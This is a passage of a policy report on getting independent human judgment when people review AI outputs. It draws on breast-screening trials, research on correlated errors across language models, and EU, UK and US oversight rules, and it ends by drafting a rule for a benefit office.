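### When radiologists saw the AI's score

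Four recent studies added an AI to this process, and they differ in what radiologists knew before they answered. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports MASAI, a randomized trial of about 106,000 Swedish women. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) covers 461,818 women in Germany, where radiologists chose whether to use the AI. *Artificial intelligence for breast cancer detection in screening mammography in Sweden* (Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues, 2023) covers 55,581 women at a Stockholm hospital. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* (Lehnen, Polenske and colleagues, 2026) covers 15,356 women in Germany.

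| Study | What radiologists saw before answering | Cancers per 1,000 women with AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hernström and colleagues | The AI's risk score, but not its marks on the image | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Eisemann and colleagues | A "normal" tag on scans the AI considered clear | 6.7 | 5.7 |
| Dembrower and colleagues | Nothing from the AI or the other radiologist | 4.7 with one radiologist, 4.8 with two | 4.5 |
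| Lehnen and colleagues | Nothing from the AI | 7.5 | 6.8 |

The rows can't be compared with each other, because the women, software and procedures all differed. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a review, advises against using a pooled figure that includes the two Swedish trials, because those trials were designed to answer different questions.

The largest relative gain came from MASAI, where radiologists were the least independent of the AI. They could see its risk score in their list of cases and beside the image. Women with low or intermediate scores had one reader instead of two. Radiologists were instructed to recall women with the highest 1 percent of scores unless the finding was an obvious false alarm. Readings fell by 44 percent, and false alarms did not rise significantly.

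HealthDay's *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate* (2026) reports that, in the trial's final results, 1.55 women per 1,000 in the AI group had cancers diagnosed between screenings, compared with 1.76 in the other group. This is reassuring because a single radiologist who had already seen a low score might have overlooked cancers the AI missed.

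So a screening programme can find more cancers with less independence, and a woman being screened would have good reason to prefer the MASAI arrangement. But a hospital that used it could not count a radiologist's agreement with a high score as a separate finding. The MASAI trial also can't show whether hiding the score would have worked even better, because it had no group whose scans were read with the score hidden. England launched a trial in November 2026 that is set to involve nearly 700,000 women, according to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026). That trial would be large enough to compare hidden and visible scores if its organizers chose to.

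The German system that Eisemann and colleagues studied had two procedures. In the one for scans the AI rated highly suspicious, the radiologist first read the scan without the AI's help. If she judged it clear, an alert appeared and she could reconsider. Radiologists saw 2,233 of these alerts and accepted 1,077, which led to 204 cancer diagnoses. Each of those 204 has a record of the radiologist's first answer, which shows that she would have called the scan clear without the AI.

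The study provides much less evidence about the scans the AI tagged as normal, because radiologists saw the tag before they started. They spent a median of 16 seconds on these scans and 30 seconds on scans with no tag or alert. The tagged scans may have been easier, or the radiologists may have looked less carefully. They sent about 5 percent of "normal" scans to a consensus meeting whether or not anyone could see the tag, which suggests that they still examined them. But they found 1.3 cancers per 10,000 of these scans when at least one reader used the AI, and 2.3 when neither did. The counts are tiny (20 cancers against 25) and radiologists chose when to use the AI, so the gap could easily be due to chance or a difference in the scans.

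### When they saw nothing

Dembrower and colleagues had two radiologists and an AI read separately, so they could compare every combination of the three on the same women. Two radiologists found 250 cancers, one radiologist and the AI found 261, and all three together found 269. These totals depend both on the separate first readings and on the consensus discussion that followed, where radiologists could see the AI's score and marks.

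In that discussion, radiologists seem to have trusted the AI too little. AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?* reports that the discussion led to a recall for 4.6 percent of women whom only the AI had flagged, and for 14.2 percent of those whom only one radiologist had flagged. Yet 22 percent of the recalled women in the AI group had cancer, compared with 3.4 percent in the other. Radiologists recalled only the most worrying of the AI's cases, which explains part of that gap. Even so, about 1 percent of all women flagged only by the AI were diagnosed with cancer, roughly twice the rate among those flagged only by one radiologist. The AI may have found other cancers that the discussion dismissed. Keeping the first answers separate does not ensure that people will weigh them sensibly afterwards.

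The strictest separation was in GEMINI, a British study. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* reports that neither the two readers nor the arbitrator could see the AI's output. If they decided against a recall but the AI had flagged the case for recall, two or three senior readers reviewed the case with the AI's marks visible. The clinic therefore recorded a complete human decision before the AI could affect it.

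### What independence costs

A third reader creates more work even if it is a machine. In the study by Lehnen and colleagues, the AI found 10 cancers that both radiologists had missed. It also raised the number of consensus cases from 1,403 to 2,264 and the number of recalls from 689 to 838. That is about 86 more discussions and 15 more recalls for each extra cancer. The radiologists found 13 cancers that the AI had missed, including four of an aggressive type, so dropping them would have been a poor way to save money.

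A second human reader also adds a lot of work. *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading* found that second readings of 99,013 mammograms revealed 82 more cancers, or about one for every 1,200 readings. Replacing that reader with an AI saves time, but less than the drop in first and second readings suggests. In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026) simulated the change for Google's system using British records. First and second readings by people fell by 46 percent, but arbitration readings rose by 60 percent, and total reading time fell by 32 percent.

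The confirmation tree takes more human judgments than plain AI advice, which needs only one person per case. Across the ten datasets, tie-breakers added very roughly 5 to 11 judgments for each additional correct decision. Choosing accurate tie-breakers improves the results. People in the least accurate third did 17 percentage points better in the tree than with AI advice when the tie-breaker came from the most accurate third, but about a point worse when the tie-breaker came from their own third. Since most cases never reach the tie-breaker, a hospital could reserve its senior doctors for that job.

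Independence can also cause delay. When Kelly and colleagues ran Google's system at London clinics, without letting it affect anyone's care, the AI typically finished within 18 minutes of the scan, while the first human reading came after about two days. Two days rarely matter in screening, but a hospital that suspects bleeding in the brain should act on the AI's warning without waiting for a doctor who hasn't seen it. It should still get that doctor's blind reading as soon as it can, ideally before any step it can't undo. The hospital could also move urgent scans up the queue without telling the reader why, though a scan's position would then reveal the AI's judgment unless some ordinary scans were placed near the front too.

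Ms Doyle's case is not urgent in this way. The office can keep paying her for another week while a second caseworker reads the file, and it risks at most having to recover about £200 of benefit.

### When a random sample is enough

An office that can't do a blind review of every case can do one on a random sample. This is enough if the office mainly wants to know how often the tool is wrong or how often staff copy it, and if individual mistakes are small and easy to reverse. A streaming service that removes spam comments might reasonably rely on a sample. The sample must include cases the tool did not flag, because otherwise the office won't learn what the tool misses.

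The sample size depends on how much copying the office needs to detect. The office would need about 1,300 blind reviews and 1,300 open ones to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a gap as small as the one in English breast screening (69.8 against 74.7 percent). It would need about 100 of each to have the same chance of detecting a gap as large as the one in the MIT Solve experiment (54 against 73 percent).

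The office can use a blind review of a sample of claims to assess its procedure, but the review doesn't protect people whose claims aren't in the sample. If the office reviews one claim in twenty blind, Ms Doyle has a 95 percent chance of getting only the ordinary check. When a decision can take away someone's income or liberty, the office needs a separate judgment in that person's own case, at least before the decision becomes final.

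## Reviewers who rely on AI tools or are less accurate than the AI

The caseworker who gives Ms Doyle a separate judgment may use AI herself. Suppose the office hides the fraud tool's flag from her, but her screen opens with a language model's summary of the file. She uses an AI search to look up the rule on loans and asks a chatbot whether the deposits look like wages. The log records the review as blind because she never saw the fraud tool's answer. But if these models tend to misread the same files as the fraud tool, she may still repeat its mistake.

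If the fraud tool and the chatbot run on the same underlying model, a reviewer who consults the chatbot is close to asking the same source twice. The office can ask its suppliers whether they do. Buying the chatbot from another company helps, though less than one might expect.

### How often models make the same mistakes

Models from different companies learn from much of the same text, so they can pick up the same misconceptions. Models in one family also share a design and often some of their training. Models can share preferences too, and Yang, Liwang and colleagues (2026), in *JABER*, give the example of AI judges that all favour the longer of two answers, or the one listed first.

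*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models' answers to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60 percent of the time. Random choice would give 33 percent, but some agreement above that is expected because some wrong options are more plausible than others. Pairs from the same company agreed on more mistakes, as did pairs of more accurate models, even from different companies. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that the models that failed a question on its legal test picked the same wrong option 87 percent of the time. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3 percent, below the best single model's 90.5 percent.

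The pattern also appears in forecasting. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports that the errors of three models on 568 questions had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. The human range comes from other research, so the comparison is rough.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, worked out how many independent votes a panel of models is worth. Nine models from seven families read 1,000 pairs of sentences and judged whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. If k judges have an average error correlation of φ, they are worth about this many independent votes:

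k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

The nine models had an average correlation of 0.39, which makes them worth 2.2 independent votes. They agreed unanimously on 319 pairs and were wrong on 9.1 percent of those, whereas independent judges would have been wrong on about 0.02 percent. In each of the three most correlated pairs of models, the two models came from different companies. Kohli took the majority view of 100 people as the right answer, so some of these errors may be defensible readings that the models share. Kohli estimated that human panels were worth 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes, but used pooled answers rather than tracking individual people.

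For an office, the important figure is how often two checkers accept the same false claim. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for it. If the checkers accept a false claim with probabilities p₁ and p₂, and their errors have a correlation of ρ, the probability that both accept it is:

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

In the invented benefit office, the tool wrongly flags 80 of 800 honest claims. Suppose a second model is also wrong on 10 percent of claims. Gorbett and colleagues found average correlations of 0.36 between models of the same family and 0.26 between models of different families. The table applies these correlations to the office and also includes the caseworker from the earlier example.

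| Second checker | Correlation with the tool's errors | Tool's 80 mistakes repeated | Ratio of its agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model, 90% accurate | 0 | 8 | 9 |
| Model from another family, 90% accurate | 0.26 | 27 | 2.8 |
| Model from the same family, 90% accurate | 0.36 | 34 | 2.2 |
| Caseworker, 85% accurate | 0 | 12 | 5.7 |

The caseworker is less accurate than either correlated model, but her agreement is stronger evidence that the tool is right, as long as her mistakes are unrelated to the tool's. They will be related if she gets her view of the claim from a chatbot.

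Real pairs of models gained even less from mixing families than the table suggests. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open models, using simple classifiers that read each model's internal activity. Pairs from different families accepted the same false claim 8.9 percent of the time, compared with 9.8 percent for pairs from the same family. With another type of classifier, mixed pairs did slightly worse. A model from another family may share fewer of the first one's mistakes but make more of its own, so when an office chooses a second model, its accuracy matters as well as its supplier.

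### Where the comparison with accomplices fails

The judges in *Hudson* did not let one robber support the other, and an office could likewise refuse to let one model support another. That would be safe but cruder than necessary, because an office, unlike the court, can run both models on settled claims and count the mistakes they share. It can then replace one model or give the second records that the first never read. By Kohli's formula, halving the correlation among the nine judges would make them worth 3.5 votes instead of 2.2.

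The office needs the right answers to those settled claims, and it shouldn't get them from a third model. Kim and colleagues found that models acting as judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, because they marked shared mistakes as correct.

Gorbett and colleagues offer a partial test for shared mistakes that doesn't require knowing the correct answers. The office gives each model a statement and its opposite separately, for instance that Ms Doyle declared a payment and that she did not. If both models accept both statements, they have certainly made the same mistake. But the test misses cases where both models accept the false statement and reject the true one, so it gives only a minimum for the number of shared mistakes.

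### Deciding whether to buy another check

An office that has paid for two or three checks must decide whether to accept the result or pay for another. JABER is a method for making that choice when people and AI label data. It allows for two explanations when reviewers agree: the label may be right, or it may be wrong and the reviewers may share a bias towards it. After each check, the options under JABER are to accept the label, get another opinion on it, get a fresh label, pay for a final ruling or leave the case unresolved.

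Suppose a flagged claim has a 69 percent chance of being fraudulent. Each further checker normally supports a correct flag 80 percent of the time and a wrong one 20 percent of the time. But there is a one-in-five chance that the checkers share a habit of reading regular deposits as wages. In that case, each supports a correct flag 98 percent of the time and a wrong one 80 percent of the time.

Three checks now support the flag. Treating them as independent would put the chance of fraud at 99 percent, but accounting for the possible bias lowers it to 93 percent. More checks of the same kind may never resolve the question. If four in five of a long series support the flag, the probability levels off at 90 percent, because that pattern would appear if the flag were correct and the bias absent, or if the flag were wrong and the bias present. The office needs a check that the bias does not affect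 in the same way, such as a call to Ms Doyle's brother.

Yang and colleagues found that repeated checking failed almost completely in one public set of AI judgments. On deliberately tricky questions, later checks supported the first answer 68.8 percent of the time when it was right and 68.5 percent when it was wrong, a likelihood ratio of almost exactly 1.

They also describe a case in which different evidence corrected a mistake. The false claim was that *The Hobbit* was not published on 21 September 1937. The first label correctly rejected it, but the researchers had given the next two checkers a background note with the date 22 September, and both accepted the claim. JABER put the probability that the new label was right at 76 percent and requested a final ruling. The last checker, which had not received the note, looked up the date itself and restored the correct label.

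The evidence that JABER improves on simpler methods is weaker. In the test that included *The Hobbit*, it labelled all 40 claims correctly, while a version that assumed the checks were independent got one wrong. Every checker in that test was a model, so the result isn't direct evidence about human reviewers. JABER's total cost, which included penalties for wrong and unresolved labels, was 2.7 percent lower than that of a version that estimated error and bias separately, but 19 percent higher with smaller penalties.

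### When the AI is more accurate than the reviewer

A reviewer who uses no AI may still be worse at the task than the AI she checks. Suppose the AI is right in 95 percent of cases and the reviewer in 80 percent, and their errors are unrelated. In 1,000 cases, both are right 760 times, only the AI is right 190 times, only the reviewer is right 40 times, and both are wrong 10 times.

Her judgment is still useful evidence. When she agrees with the AI, the answer is right 99 percent of the time, and when she disagrees, the AI is right only 83 percent of the time. Whether her review improves the final decisions depends on how their 230 disagreements are resolved.

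| What settles a disagreement | Right decisions per 1,000 |
|---|---|
| The reviewer overrules the AI | 800 |
| A second reviewer, also 80% accurate, decides | 944 |
| The AI's answer stands | 950 |
| An inquiry that is right 90% of the time decides | 967 |

Letting the reviewer overrule the AI corrects 40 mistakes and introduces 190. It is better to treat her disagreement as a signal that someone should look further. To improve on the AI alone, that further check only has to be right in more than 83 percent of the cases where the two disagree, even if this is lower than the AI's overall accuracy.

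Yang and colleagues found something similar in a set of relevance ratings. Follow-up judgments supported the first label 17 percentage points more often when it was right than when it was wrong, so they helped to detect errors. But the reviewers' replacement labels were wrong more often than the originals, so an organization that simply adopted them would have lost accuracy.

A reviewer's disagreement with the AI can still justify delaying a decision. If half of all claims are fraudulent, a claim that the AI calls fraudulent and the reviewer calls honest has an 83 percent chance of being fraudulent. An office that stops payments only when the chance of fraud is at least 90 percent should keep paying until it learns more. It might even give the reviewer a permanent veto over stopping payments, and accept more mistakes overall, if it considers cutting off an honest claimant much worse than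 paying a dishonest one.

As the AI improves, the office has to investigate more of the reviewer's doubts for each mistake it finds. If the AI were right 99.9 percent of the time and the reviewer still 80 percent, the office would carry out about 250 inquiries per mistake found. That many might be worthwhile when the decision is a prison sentence, but hardly when it is a parking fine.

### Checking something other than the conclusion

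The reviewer could also check other evidence instead of repeating the AI's task. A caseworker may be worse than the tool at spotting fraud in a bank statement, but she can read a loan agreement or ask an employer whether the applicant works there. A doctor who is worse than an AI at reading scans can order a biopsy. An engineer who doubts an AI's estimate of the load on a beam can put a gauge on it. The accuracy of the decision then depends more on the document, test or measurement than on how well the reviewer can do the AI's task.

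The result a reviewer uses to check the AI must be able to contradict it, and preferably the AI should not have chosen that result. Yang and colleagues had a language model answer health questions using written passages. The model was right 92.5 percent of the time when the researchers gave it a passage they had selected because it supported the correct answer, and 80 percent of the time when they gave it two conflicting passages. A caseworker who reads only the document that the fraud tool cites is in a worse position than the model in either case, because if the tool is wrong, it may have cited a misleading document.

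In mathematics and software, a person can sometimes check an AI's work without understanding it. If the AI writes a proof in a formal language such as Lean, a small program can check every step by fixed rules. The program does not reason the way the AI does, so an argument that only sounds convincing will not pass.

The person still has to check that the AI proved the right thing. Suppose an engineer wants proof that a program sorts lists correctly, but the formal statement requires only that the output be in order. A program that always returns an empty list satisfies that statement, since an empty list is in order. A reviewer can notice by reading the statement carefully that it never requires the output to contain the original items, even if she can't follow any of the proof.

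### Judgments that people still make better

People still seem to be better than AI at judging which research is worth doing. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked experienced AI safety researchers to score research proposals, discuss their disagreements in pairs and then revise their scores. Baig and colleagues used the clearest results to build 92 pairs of proposals in which the researchers preferred one to the other. The best model, Claude Fable 5, chose the preferred proposal 60 percent of the time, compared with an estimated 77 percent for researchers. The model's figure could be off by about ten points in either direction because there were so few pairs. The test also measures agreement with researchers, who could all be wrong about which project would succeed.

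*IdeaTaste* (2026) compared more than 90,000 AI-written proposals with the work of human research communities in four areas of computing. The AI proposals fell well short of matching what those communities chose to pursue. This comparison also measures resemblance, but experts who did not know which proposals came from AI rated the AI proposals lower too, especially on expected success.

The gap extends to ordinary research work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) tested models on tasks that staff at the research group Epoch AI do regularly, such as planning projects, and the leading models scored 65 percent on average. A month later, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that none of six models met the group's standard for employees. Both papers tested how well models do the work, and a person who does it well may still miss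 an AI's mistakes.

For now, a laboratory that uses AI for much of its work has good reason to ask researchers for a blind judgment on which projects to fund. It would need to repeat the comparison with each new model, because Baig and colleagues think future models could close the gap on their test.

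## What present oversight rules say about independence

Oversight law seldom requires a person to judge a case before seeing the AI's answer, though a laboratory can choose to ask this of its researchers. Most rules require an organization to involve a person in the decision, or give that person the power to overrule the AI. A few require the person to judge the case for themselves, but still let them see the AI's answer first.

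### The EU's AI Act

The AI Act regulates "high-risk" AI systems, including many that help decide who gets public benefits, school places or jobs. Article 14 requires the companies that build these systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Under the current text, published in the European Commission's *Article 14*, the person overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret and override its output, stop the system, and "remain aware" of automation bias.

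If the invented benefit office were in the EU, Article 14 would give the caseworker considerable power over the fraud tool. But she could have that power, understand automation bias, and still anchor on the red banner. In the experiment by Beck and colleagues, early exposure to the AI's mistakes did not make workers more accurate later.

Article 14 treats the caseworker as the supervisor of a machine, so it assumes that she sees the machine's output. An office could still hide the flag until she had recorded her own answer. If it hid the flag permanently, as the DWP does with its risk ratings, someone else would have to supervise the tool.

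### What "separately" means

Paragraph 5 of Article 14 sets a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, which matches people to a database by features such as their face or voice, without their active involvement. One of the European Commission's examples is a system that identifies a suspected burglar from a security camera on private property. Nobody may act on a match unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have "separately verified and confirmed" it.

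At a minimum, this requirement should mean that each person compares the images herself, so a second signature on a colleague's report would not be enough. It could also mean that neither person knows the other's answer. The Act's preamble supports the weaker reading. *Recital 73* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) allows both people to work for the same organization, and one of them may be the system's operator. The requirement should not cause unnecessary burden or delay, and having the system log the two verifications automatically could be enough.

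A log can record that two people clicked "confirm" without recording whether the second watched the first do it. On the weaker reading, the FBI's check of Brandon Mayfield's fingerprint would probably have qualified, because the second examiner compared the prints himself, even though he knew his colleague's conclusion. A recital does not bind courts as an article does, and a judge could reasonably hold that a person who knows the first answer has not verified the match separately.

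The Act also allows EU or national law to waive the two-person check in policing, migration, border control and asylum, where that law considers it disproportionate. So a stadium that uses its cameras to identify a troublemaker would need two people to verify the match, but police who want to arrest him might not. Article 26 gives him a weaker protection, which bars police from making a decision with adverse legal effects based solely on a match from recorded footage. The Detroit police could have met that condition when they arrested Robert Williams, because they also had a lineup identification.

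### A later start and some draft guidance

These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026 for the uses that the Act lists separately, such as benefits and biometrics. The Digital Omnibus, a set of amendments described in Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), postponed that date to 2 December 2027. For AI in products that already need outside safety approval, the new start date is 2 August 2028, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14*.

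The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explain which systems count as high-risk. They are not binding and do not interpret Article 14. The Commission plans further guidelines on what high-risk systems must do. Under the draft, a supplier cannot avoid the high-risk rules simply by requiring a person to approve the output. If a system gives a specific recommendation about a case, the draft treats the system as playing "a decisive role", even though an official makes the decision.

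The draft also accounts for the influence an AI can have on an official by choosing what she reads. Software that sorts visa documents into fixed folders can be exempt from the high-risk rules, but only if it does not hide documents, rank them by merit or label some as more useful than others. This sensibly addresses selection dependence, but it affects only how the law classifies the software.

Another exemption gives organizations a reason to let people decide first. It covers software that compares a completed human assessment with past decisions and reports unusual differences. The software may not replace or influence the assessment without "proper" human review, which the European Commission takes to mean that the reviewer considers the evidence behind the original assessment as well as the software's result. An office could rely on this exemption for software that checks whether its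 caseworkers' past decisions were consistent, but not for a tool that profiles claimants like Ms Doyle to predict fraud, because the Act always treats such profiling as high-risk when it is part of a listed use.

### When a score is already a decision

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly serious effects on a person. An organization may still make such decisions if a contract requires it, the law authorizes it or the person explicitly consents. When the basis is contract or consent, the person can at least give their side, contest the decision and ask for a human to intervene.

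The word "solely" seems to let an organization avoid these limits by having an employee approve each result. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) made that harder in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), known as the SCHUFA case. A lender in Germany refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA, a credit agency, supplied negative information about her. SCHUFA told her her score and roughly how it calculated scores, but treated the weight of each factor as a trade secret. It added that lenders, not SCHUFA, made the decisions.

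The German court that referred the case saw a gap in the law. If only the lender's refusal counted as an automated decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain its scoring. The lender could not explain it either, because it did not have the information.

The National Law Review reports that SCHUFA argued any harm came from the lenders' own independent decisions, but the CJEU rejected this. The court held that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on the score. Verfassungsblog (2023) notes that the CJEU relied on the German court's account of lending practice, in which a low score almost always led to a refusal.

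The CJEU therefore asked how much the second decision depended on the first, which is close to asking for a copying rate. But it did not say how strong the reliance has to be. And if the scores were accurate, a lender that judged every application without seeing the scores might also refuse nearly everyone with a low one.

The ruling also does not require an independent check. SCHUFA can still calculate scores if one of the exceptions applies and people have the required safeguards. If the benefit office bought its fraud scores from an outside company and nearly always followed them, Ms Doyle could argue that the company had already made the decision about her. A judge would have to decide whether the ruling's reasoning about credit agencies applies to fraud scores.

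The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) recommends a similar approach for all automated decisions, though its 2025 paper does not offer a legal interpretation. If staff rely heavily on a system's recommendations, the EDPS says the organization should presume the process is automated and oversee it accordingly. It calls oversight "meaningful" if a person's active involvement improves the quality of decisions. The radiologists in Sweden's MASAI trial might well meet that standard, even though they had seen the AI's score.

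### Meaningful involvement in Britain

The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 rewrote Britain's version of Article 22. It defines a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it. Approval by someone who never looks at the case should therefore not count, but the Act does not require reviewers to form a view before seeing the AI's. Anyone applying the test must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached through profiling. The Act also allows more fully automated decisions than the old law did, with safeguards such as the right to contest them and stricter limits where sensitive data is involved.

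The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator, gives more practical advice in its audit toolkit. Its *Human review* calls for reviewers with the knowledge, authority and independence to challenge decisions, and enough time for each case. Independence here seems to mean mainly a reviewer's position in the organization, since the ICO tells employers to reflect it in reporting lines and job descriptions. This would help a caseworker whose manager punishes her for rejecting flags, but even a caseworker with a supportive manager could still be swayed by the tool's answer on her screen.

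The ICO also expects organizations to log every time a reviewer overrides the AI, with her reasons. If she has to explain only her rejections, agreeing becomes easier, which is the imbalance that Beck and colleagues tested. Elsewhere the toolkit asks organizations to log review decisions in general, including what the reviewer considered. An organization that also recorded this when reviewers agreed with the AI could avoid the imbalance.

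The ICO toolkit's most useful suggestion is "mystery shopping", which uses deliberately misleading information to check whether a reviewer's input is meaningful. The ICO's description is hard to follow, but the sensible version is to show the reviewer a wrong AI answer and see whether they disagree. This tests the reviewer's actual behavior, while most rules only specify what a reviewer must be able to do. But the ICO lists it as an option to consider, so an organization can skip it.

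### Californian businesses and American health insurers

California defines human involvement in more detail than the GDPR does. Regulations that the state's privacy agency completed in 2025 cover technology that replaces or substantially replaces human judgment in important decisions, such as those about jobs, loans and housing. Businesses using such technology must comply from January 2027. Human involvement requires someone who knows how to interpret the technology's output, analyses it together with any other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision.

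The Californian definition requires a reviewer to analyse the AI's output, which rules out one who clicks "confirm" without looking. But a blind reviewer can't analyse an output she never sees. An employee who, like the DWP's staff, decides without knowing the model's rating might therefore not count as involved, although her judgment is more independent than that of a reviewer who does count. (The regulations apply to businesses, so they would not cover a benefit office.) A business could solve this by recording the reviewer's own answer before showing her the AI's.

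These rules are meant to prevent reviews like those reported at the American health insurer Cigna. In 2023 ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that Cigna's doctors had rejected more than 300,000 payment requests over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A computer program had picked out requests whose treatment and diagnosis were not on a list of approved pairs, and the doctors signed off on the rejections in batches.

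Cigna disputed the report, saying that the program was simple sorting software, not AI, and that nobody went without care because the reviews took place after treatment. That is a fair answer to the charge that the program kept patients from getting treatment, but patients could still be left with the bill. Nobody can read a medical file in 1.2 seconds, so the doctors' signatures added almost nothing to the program's result. A slower pace would not prove that a doctor had reached a separate judgment, because she might spend ten minutes reading the program's reasons.

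California passed a law in 2024 that bars AI from denying, delaying or changing care because the care is not medically necessary. Only a licensed physician or another qualified health professional may make that decision, after considering the patient's history, individual circumstances and doctor's recommendation. The law still lets software approve care without a clinician. This is a sensible use of clinicians' time, because a wrong approval usually costs money rather than harming someone's health, as a wrong denial can.

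The California law does not stop the clinician from seeing the AI's recommendation before forming their own judgment. It requires the AI to consider the patient's records and circumstances, so the clinician may rely on much the same evidence as the AI. Patients benefit when both read the file, but if it omits an earlier treatment that failed, both may conclude that the patient should try that treatment first. A call to the patient's doctor could reveal the omission.

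Arizona's law, in force since July 2026, comes closer to requiring a separate judgment. An insurer's medical director must personally review a denial based on medical necessity and exercise "independent medical judgment", and may not rely solely on a recommendation from any other source. But "solely" leaves the same gap as in the GDPR. A director could read the AI's recommendation, glance at the file and truthfully say that she relied on both.

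### The rules side by side

| Rule | Who checks | What the checker may see first | Is separate evidence required? | Does anyone test the check? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 14 generally | A person assigned to oversee the system | The AI's answer | No | The article sets no test of reviewers |
| AI Act, Article 14(5) | At least two trained people | The AI's match, and perhaps each other's answers | No | A log of both checks may be enough |
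| GDPR, Article 22 | A person, if the organization wants to avoid the limits on automated decisions | The AI's answer | No | Courts and regulators, usually after a complaint |
| UK 2025 Act | A person with "meaningful" involvement | The AI's answer | No | The ICO suggests tests with misleading information |
| California's privacy regulations | Someone able to interpret the output and change the decision | The AI's answer | Other relevant information, which the AI may also have used | No routine test of reviewers |
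| California's health insurance law | A licensed clinician | The AI's answer | The patient's records, which the AI also uses | The state can inspect the AI tool |
| Arizona's health insurance law | The insurer's medical director | The AI's answer | No, but she may not rely solely on a recommendation | No routine test of reviewers |

None of these rules is as strict as Detroit's requirement of "additional independent reliable evidence" before an arrest, partly because most of them cover many kinds of decision. A rule for every high-risk system can't list the right kind of evidence for each decision, whether it concerns a loan, a scan or an exam grade. But it could require an organization to name that evidence itself, or to record the reviewer's answer before showing her the AI's. Htin, in *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*, similarly suggests that a judge enter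 her reasoning before seeing a defendant's risk score, and that the system prompt her to reconcile the two if they diverge.

The last column matters most for Article 14, because regulators have yet to show how they will enforce it. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes possible tests, from simple checklists to expensive experiments on whether oversight works. A checklist could show that the caseworker has an override button and has attended a course on automation bias, but finding out how often she copies the tool's answer would take an experiment.

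### Does requiring a person make things worse?

Some critics think oversight rules do harm even when organizations obey them. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2022) examined 41 laws, proposals and official guidance documents from around the world. Twenty of them, including the GDPR, restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means. Others require more. Washington State, for example, lets public agencies use facial recognition in high-impact decisions only if those decisions receive "meaningful human review".

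Green argues that most research shows people can't reliably perform the oversight these policies require. The policies still reassure the public, so a government can adopt an unreliable or unfair tool by promising that an official will check its answers. If the tool then harms someone, the agency and the vendor can blame the official.

The first part of this argument does not hold for every kind of review. The law students in Los Angeles caught most of their assistant's mistakes, and breast screening programmes have found more cancers when radiologists work with AI. But those reviewers had training and a task that suited them, and most oversight rules do not guarantee these conditions. Green's survey also can't show that the rules led agencies to buy worse tools, because it covers what the policies require, not what agencies would have bought without them.

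Still, businesses do have the incentive Green describes, because both the GDPR and the Californian regulations let them avoid some duties by adding a person to the process. Public assurances that a person makes the decision also don't show that the person's check is independent. The DWP hides its model's risk ratings from the staff who review advances, but its statement that "real people always make the final call" would also be true if they saw every rating and followed it.

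Green would let governments keep using algorithms and human oversight, but an agency would first have to explain in writing why a tool suits the decision and give evidence that its proposed form of oversight works. The agency could use the tool only after the public had reviewed and approved that explanation. This would rightly put the burden of proof on the agency, although a public review could easily miss a technical problem such as shared evidence.

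A good reply to part of Green's criticism is that human review does more than catch errors. Someone has to answer for a decision to stop Ms Doyle's benefits, and she should have a chance to tell that person her side. Green cites Binns, who argues that individual justice needs human judgment where a decision depends on ethics or context, and Citron, who describes how automation can deprive people of notice and a real chance to challenge decisions. Green also cites Huq's doubts about a general right to a human decision. One can share those doubts and still think that someone about to lose her income should be able to speak to an official.

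The reply works less well for accountability than for the right to be heard. An official who lacked the time or information to find a mistake can take the blame for it, but that does little to prevent the next one. Htin writes that after an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, prosecutors charged the safety driver with negligent homicide, while Uber settled with the victim's family. According to Htin, social workers who use predictive tools can likewise be blamed for ignoring the tool if a tragedy follows, and for enforcing its bias if they obey it.

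A hearing can also improve the evidence, a point the reply often omits. Ms Doyle can tell the caseworker about the loan, which the bank statement does not show. The hearing should come before her benefits stop, or she may go without money while she waits. She also needs to know what she is answering. If the office tells her only that a computer rated her claim as high-risk, she has no reason to mention the loan.

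## Writing and auditing a rule that requires an independent check

The benefit office could adopt a rule that gives Ms Doyle a chance to mention the loan before her payments stop. The rule could also require a caseworker to form her own judgment before seeing the tool's answer, which most existing statutes do not require. The draft below is this report's own, and no legislature or regulator has adopted it. It applies when the office wants to stop or cut someone's benefits because its fraud tool flagged the claim.

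1. A caseworker who does not know the tool's answer must record her own answer and her reasons. The system must lock this record before it shows her the tool's answer or anything the tool has written.
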